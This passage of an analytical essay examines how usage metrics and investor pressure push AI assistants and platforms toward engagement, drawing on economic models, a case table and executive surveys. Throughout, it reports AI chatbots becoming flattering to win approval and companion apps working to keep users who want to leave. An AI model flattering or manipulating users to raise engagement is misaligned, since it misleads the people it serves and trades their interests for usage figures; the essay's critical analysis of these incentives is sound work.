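Every measure here is easy to game on its own. Using several together can make this harder, if what improves one worsens another. Hiding the button that summons a human would increase paid resolutions, but also the number of people who phone the company the next day. Padding an answer increases minutes of use, but also minutes per solved problem. There is some evidence that using several measures helps. In testing, before one version of Meta's character chatbot failed with users, a second set of prompts had shown a problem that the first set missed.

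A company that adds its measures together can end up rewarding flattery. Suppose it sums an assistant's success rate and satisfaction score. An honest version that scores 85 and 70 totals 155, and loses to a flattering version that scores 80 and 78, for 158. If the company instead requires a success rate of at least 85 before it considers satisfaction, the honest version wins. Minimum levels are cruder than a weighted score, but they prevent a team from offsetting a decline in accuracy with higher satisfaction.

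More measures also give a company more results to choose from when it reports to investors. If ten independent measures each have a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. A company that publishes only the measures that improved could therefore report progress when nothing had changed. To prevent this, it would have to commit to the list in advance and publish every measure each time.

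Even a long list of measures leaves things out. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's duties, strong rewards for those duties can draw effort away from the rest. The same applies to product teams. If nobody measures whether users keep up their friendships, a team with a large bonus for solved problems and satisfaction has no reason to protect those friendships. Companies could make the bonuses smaller. They could also leave at least one measure, such as a survey of former users, out of both training and pay, so that nobody on the product team gains by raising it.

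## What the cases share and where they differ

Watch time at YouTube is the only usage figure for which outsiders have evidence of all four steps: reporting it to investors, setting it as an internal target, using it as a launch criterion and using it as a training signal. YouTube took these steps in almost the reverse order, starting with the training signal and reporting to investors last.

In the table, D (documented) marks a step supported by a company's own account, a named insider or a released internal document. R (reported) marks a step that journalists learned about from unnamed sources. I (inferred) marks a step with only indirect evidence.

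| Case | Figure for investors | Internal target | Launch criterion | Training or ranking signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's feed, 2018–2020 | Daily users (D) | Points for meaningful interactions (D) | No material loss of points (D) | Predicted comments, reshares and reactions (D) |
| Instagram, 2015–2022 | Daily users across Meta's apps (D) | Minutes per user (D) | Minutes (I) | Minutes (I) |
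| YouTube, 2012–2016 | Growth in watch time (D) | A billion hours a day (D) | Watch time (D) | Watch time (D) |
| Twitter, 2014–2019 | Monthly users (D) | 550 million monthly users (D) | Monthly users (I) | None known |
| Netflix, 2024–2025 | Subscribers, then revenue (D) | Viewing (I) | None known | None known |
| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | Weekly users (D) | Return visits (R) | Users' reactions (D), daily return (R) | Thumbs clicks (D) |
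| ChatGPT from October 2025 | Weekly users (D) | A billion weekly users, 5% more daily users (R) | Return visits (I) | Return visits (I) |
| Meta AI | Monthly users (D) | Retention (I) | Predicted hearts (I) | Hearts (D) |
| Meta's AI characters | Possibly part of Meta AI's count (I) | Days active, activity per user (D) | The same two measures (D) | Predicted replies from the user (D) |
| Chai | None known | Conversation length, retention (D) | Conversation length (I) | Whether the user keeps talking (D) |
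| Talkie and Xingye | Monthly and paying users (D) | Monthly users (I) | None known | None known |
| Claude | Revenue, large customers (D) | Revenue (I) | None known | None known |

Each letter rates the evidence for only one step, so a row of Ds doesn't mean that one step caused the next. The connection between investors and internal targets is the hardest to establish. The most direct evidence for it is Greg Brockman's "north star" memo, in which he cited the coming scrutiny of OpenAI's business metrics and told staff to care less about user numbers.

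The two ChatGPT rows also rest on different kinds of source. OpenAI itself described the thumbs signal and the A/B test. Evidence for the 5% goal comes from employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and evidence for the billion-user figure comes from unnamed people cited in a Wall Street Journal report, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarizes.

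Companies rarely train on the same number they show investors. Apart from watch time, the signals in the last column are quick reactions to a single post or reply. Chai trained on whether people kept talking but isn't known to have reported this to investors, so a company can tune a chatbot for a usage figure without disclosing it.

The gaps in the table partly reflect what outsiders have been able to learn about each company. Lawsuits and a whistleblower exposed Meta's plans, and engineers at Meta and Chai published papers. Nobody has made Netflix's or MiniMax's internal documents public in the same way, so "none known" is weak evidence that these companies leave usage out of their launch decisions.

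### Inflating a number that fools nobody

A company might pad its user growth even when investors know about the padding and can subtract it. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed why managers might do the same with earnings, although many economists once argued that such padding would be pointless.

A simple version of his argument works for usage. Suppose an assistant's true growth, the part that comes from being more useful, is q. Managers can add a push, a, by sending notifications or making the assistant more flattering, and the company reports q + a. Investors see only the total. Each extra unit of growth that investors believe in is worth 0.4 to the manager, through the share price or the terms of the next funding round. The push also has a later cost of a²/2, as annoyed users leave. Therefore:

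Manager's payoff from pushing = 0.4 × (a − the push investors expect) − a²/2

The best choice is a = 0.4, whatever investors expect, and the later cost is 0.08.

| | Manager doesn't push | Manager pushes by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect no push | 0 | +0.08 |
| Investors expect a push of 0.4 | −0.16 | −0.08 |

If true growth is 5%, the company reports 5.4%, and investors subtract 0.4 points to arrive at the true figure. The manager has fooled nobody, and the company still bears the cost. But if a manager stopped pushing and reported 5%, investors would still subtract 0.4 points and wrongly conclude that growth was 4.6%. Everyone would be better off if managers didn't push and investors didn't expect them to, but then a manager could gain 0.08 by pushing.

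In Stein's full model, managers raise this year's earnings by giving up some of next year's. They keep doing so until the last dollar they gain today costs the company this much next year:

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here r is the return that shareholders require, π is the weight managers put on today's share price, and α is how strongly current earnings affect investors' forecasts. If r is 10% and managers ignore the share price, they give up no more than $1.10 next year for a dollar today, which is the right limit. If π is 0.1 and α is 0.5, they will give up as much as $1.83 for that dollar.

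Stein argues that managers care more about today's share price when they need to sell new shares. This describes OpenAI well, since it has needed billions of dollars from investors. He also thought start-ups partly escape the problem, because their current earnings are a poor guide to their future. ChatGPT's user growth was probably a better guide to OpenAI's future in 2025 than its losses were, so the company may have faced the same pressure to raise user numbers instead of earnings. When investors care more about revenue, managers have more reason to inflate revenue.

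Investor pressure explains Meta's behavior less well. Meta's founder controls a majority of the votes and its advertising business is highly profitable, so he should have less reason than Sam Altman to worry about short-term changes in the share price. Yet the most detailed records of a company pursuing engagement come from Meta. Either something besides investors is driving the company, or lawsuits have exposed more of its records.

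Stein's argument also makes it less reassuring that Facebook's shares soon recovered in 2018 after the company said it had cut time spent by 50 million hours a day. Managers who fear investors' reactions will make only the cuts they expect to cost little, and Facebook had removed minutes that earned relatively little from ads. The recovery is therefore weak evidence that investors would have tolerated the cuts Facebook decided against.

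A company could remove the temptation to push up a usage number by no longer publishing it, but investors would then rely more on the figures that remain, and in Stein's model the company would push those up instead. Facebook said in early 2019 that it would eventually stop disclosing its own user count, and it stopped five years later, according to PYMNTS's *Why Tech Giants Are Hiding, Or Shifting, User Stats*.

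### Rewarding the part that a company can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain a different distortion that doesn't require investors. A homeowner can easily see whether a contractor finished on time, but not how carefully he worked. The contractor is happy to work a certain number of hours for a fixed price and will divide them between speed and care as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, the contractor earns more from every hour he shifts from care to speed, so he shifts them all. Assuming that a job done with no care is worthless, the best contract has no bonus for speed, even if the homeowner can measure speed perfectly.

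Suppose a product team on a fixed salary works 10 days a month on an assistant, 5 on accuracy and 5 on getting users to return. If the value of its work is the square root of those two numbers multiplied together, the value is 5. With a bonus for return visits, the team works 12 days, all on getting users to return, and the value falls to zero because no days go to accuracy.

Real engineers take some pride in accuracy, so the actual loss should be smaller. Rewarding the measured task can also help both tasks if work on one makes the other easier. Fixing a coding assistant's errors probably makes it easier to bring programmers back. But a team whose assistant gives advice about quarrels might bring users back faster by making it side with them.

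Post-training may be closer to the extreme case than a team of engineers is. Engineers may preserve accuracy out of professional pride, but training preserves it only if another part of the process, such as a separate reward, protects it. When Meta's engineers increased the weight on hearts, estimated helpfulness fell, even though helpfulness still had the largest weight.

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the measured tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others. OpenAI had something like this in April 2025, when its Model Behavior team was responsible for ChatGPT's tone while others followed the usage data. The tone team noticed the flattery, but, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries write, "performance metrics won out over vibes". Dividing the work helps only if the people responsible for the unmeasured part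 can stop a launch.

### What executives say they would do

The best evidence that reporting to investors changes real decisions is about earnings. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed financial executives at 401 companies and asked what each company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter.

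| Possible response | All public companies | Technology | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance | 80% | 90% | 79% |
| Delay a new project, at a small loss of value | 55% | 72% | 53% |
| Give customers incentives to buy more this quarter | 39% | 63% | 36% |

The incentives in the last row come closest to pushing up usage. Technology companies were much more willing to offer them, though the percentages imply that only about 40 technology companies answered. Among companies that were losing money, 57% would offer them, compared with 33% of profitable ones. Most companies that run AI assistants are technology companies, and several are losing money.

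The survey also described a project that would return 16% a year at a company whose capital cost 12%. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still match analysts' forecasts, and at 59% if the project would make the company miss them by ten cents a share. When the project would cause a miss, the average was 56% for companies that gave investors a lot of earnings guidance and 64% for those that gave little.

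The private companies that answered were slightly more likely than the public ones to say they would cut spending (86%) or delay a project (59%). OpenAI's managers could therefore have felt this kind of pressure long before the company planned a listing.

These are answers about hypothetical situations from the 10% or so of executives who responded, and people don't always do what they say they would. Graham and colleagues think the true figures may be higher, since executives have little reason to admit to wasting money. The survey also took place soon after the Enron scandal, when it may have been easier to admit to cutting research than to adjusting the accounts.

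Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, studied companies' actual investment decisions. Between 1950 and 1970, regulators and stock exchanges made American companies publish financial reports more often, starting at different times for different companies. Compared with companies whose schedule didn't change, those that had to report more often cut their yearly investment in fixed assets by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets, for at least five years. Their productivity and sales growth then fell, which suggests that they had given up good projects, not just wasteful ones.

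A study cited by Kraft and colleagues found that European rules requiring extra updates did not reduce investment. Those updates could be purely narrative, and 94% of the British companies newly required to issue them gave no quarterly sales or earnings figures. Managers may react more to having to publish a number than to having to report at all, but the two studies are decades apart and in different countries.

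Evidence on customer metrics is more favorable to disclosure. *Disclosing Customer Metrics Benefits Company Value* (Bayer, Tuli and Skiera, 2018) found that telecommunications companies and airlines that disclosed such metrics did not have lower cash flows later. Investors were less uncertain about a company when its managers published forecasts of results such as customer satisfaction and retention.

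That counts against the view that publishing usage figures always damages a company. But cash flow measures what shareholders receive, and a flattering assistant could keep people subscribed while giving them bad advice. An airline has no comparable way to please passengers while harming them. Forecasts also set targets that managers can miss, as OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users.

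### Other reasons to want more usage

If investors are the main influence, a company should change its internal targets when investors start watching a different number, and it should push hardest to meet them just before a funding round or an earnings report. Five other explanations make different predictions.

Advertising should lead a company to seek the user time that earns the most, and only in products that carry ads. ChatGPT had no ads until 2026, so advertising can't easily explain the April 2025 update that made it flattering or the daily-user goal of that October. It may matter more from now on. OpenAI limited ads to the free version and an $8 plan (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). If advertising starts to affect ChatGPT's manner, it should be chattier on those plans than on the more expensive ones.

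If competition drives a company's decisions, it should act when a rival gains users, whatever its investors are doing, and this explanation best fits the timing at OpenAI. Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Turley declared his Code Orange that October, and Altman's code red came two weeks after a new Google model. Altman also postponed advertising, which he would have been unlikely to do if he had mainly wanted ad revenue. The effects of competition and investors are hard to separate completely, though, because a company that loses users to a rival may also find it harder to raise money.

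If user demand explains the warmth and agreement, companies should offer them even when nobody counts visits, and users should still be glad of them later. The protests over GPT-4o show that some of the demand was real. But the update that testers had preferred drew immediate complaints from ChatGPT's most vocal users, so demand was at least divided. Demand also can't explain why companion apps try to keep people who have said they want to leave.

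If ease of collection determines what companies train on, they should use whatever they can log in large amounts, even if investors never hear of it. This explanation fits the last column of the table better than the investor account does. OpenAI told the public about weekly users but trained on thumbs clicks, and Chai learned from messages its users were already sending. Ease of collection doesn't fully explain why Meta chose hearts, since the company could also have used thumbs-ups and preferred hearts partly because they predicted retention better.

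Finally, managers may bring habits from earlier jobs. OpenAI quickly hired thousands of people, many from large technology companies "that aim to keep users glued to a screen", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries put it. If these hires explain the focus on engagement, teams with more of them should pursue engagement more aggressively than other teams in the same company, which have the same investors. There is no public evidence comparing teams this way. Turley, who introduced usage tracking at ChatGPT, had worked at Dropbox, which stores files, and Instacart, which delivers groceries, so his interest in return visits may be normal for a product manager from any consumer company.

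Investors are rarely the best explanation for a particular change to an assistant. They may better explain why OpenAI set a goal for total weekly users in 2025, when about 95% of those users paid nothing, saw no ads and cost money to serve. But OpenAI could also reasonably hope that some of them would subscribe later.

### What weakened or reversed the pull

Sales to businesses give investors a measure to watch other than user numbers. A company with large business customers has less to gain from flattering people who pay nothing, but it may gain from wasted work. Customers who pay by the token also pay for any tokens an agent wastes, so their spending doesn't fit Friar's claim that what developers and businesses spend on OpenAI's models "grows in direct proportion to outcomes delivered".

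Legal risk raises the later cost of pushing. If the cost in the simple model doubles from a²/2 to a², the best push falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the harm from 0.08 to 0.04. Investors bear part of this cost, so they may ask a company to hold back. OpenAI's plan for adult content is the clearest example. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI shelved the plan after investors and employees raised concerns about its effect on society. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan.

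The age-checking system was also a problem, because it mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so at that rate the system would have let through about 12 million of them. Nobody outside the company can say how much the investors' objections mattered compared with this problem. Still, this is the most specific report of investors trying to influence what ChatGPT does, and they wanted its behavior to be less engaging.

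Public ridicule helped end the flattering April 2025 update, but public protests a few months later led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. Backlash also depends on people noticing the problem. They can easily notice an assistant calling someone a genius for proposing a cereal cafe, but a slight tendency to take the user's side in every argument might never cause a scandal.

Published commitments are the weakest of these restraints so far, because outsiders can't check them. OpenAI has promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that this promise will be hard to keep once ads bring in money, and hard to measure. The promise doesn't cover return visits, which OpenAI openly tracks. The company introduced break reminders in August 2025, but its example offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The announcement doesn't say how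 OpenAI would judge whether the reminders worked.

OpenAI could make its promise easier to check by publishing the average time people spend in ChatGPT. It evidently has the figure, since it told investors in late 2025 that time spent had declined slightly, according to BGR. But if it published the figure, investors might start to reward longer use, and by Stein's argument managers would have a new reason to increase it. OpenAI could avoid most of that problem by giving the figure to an independent auditor, who would report only whether the company had kept its promise.
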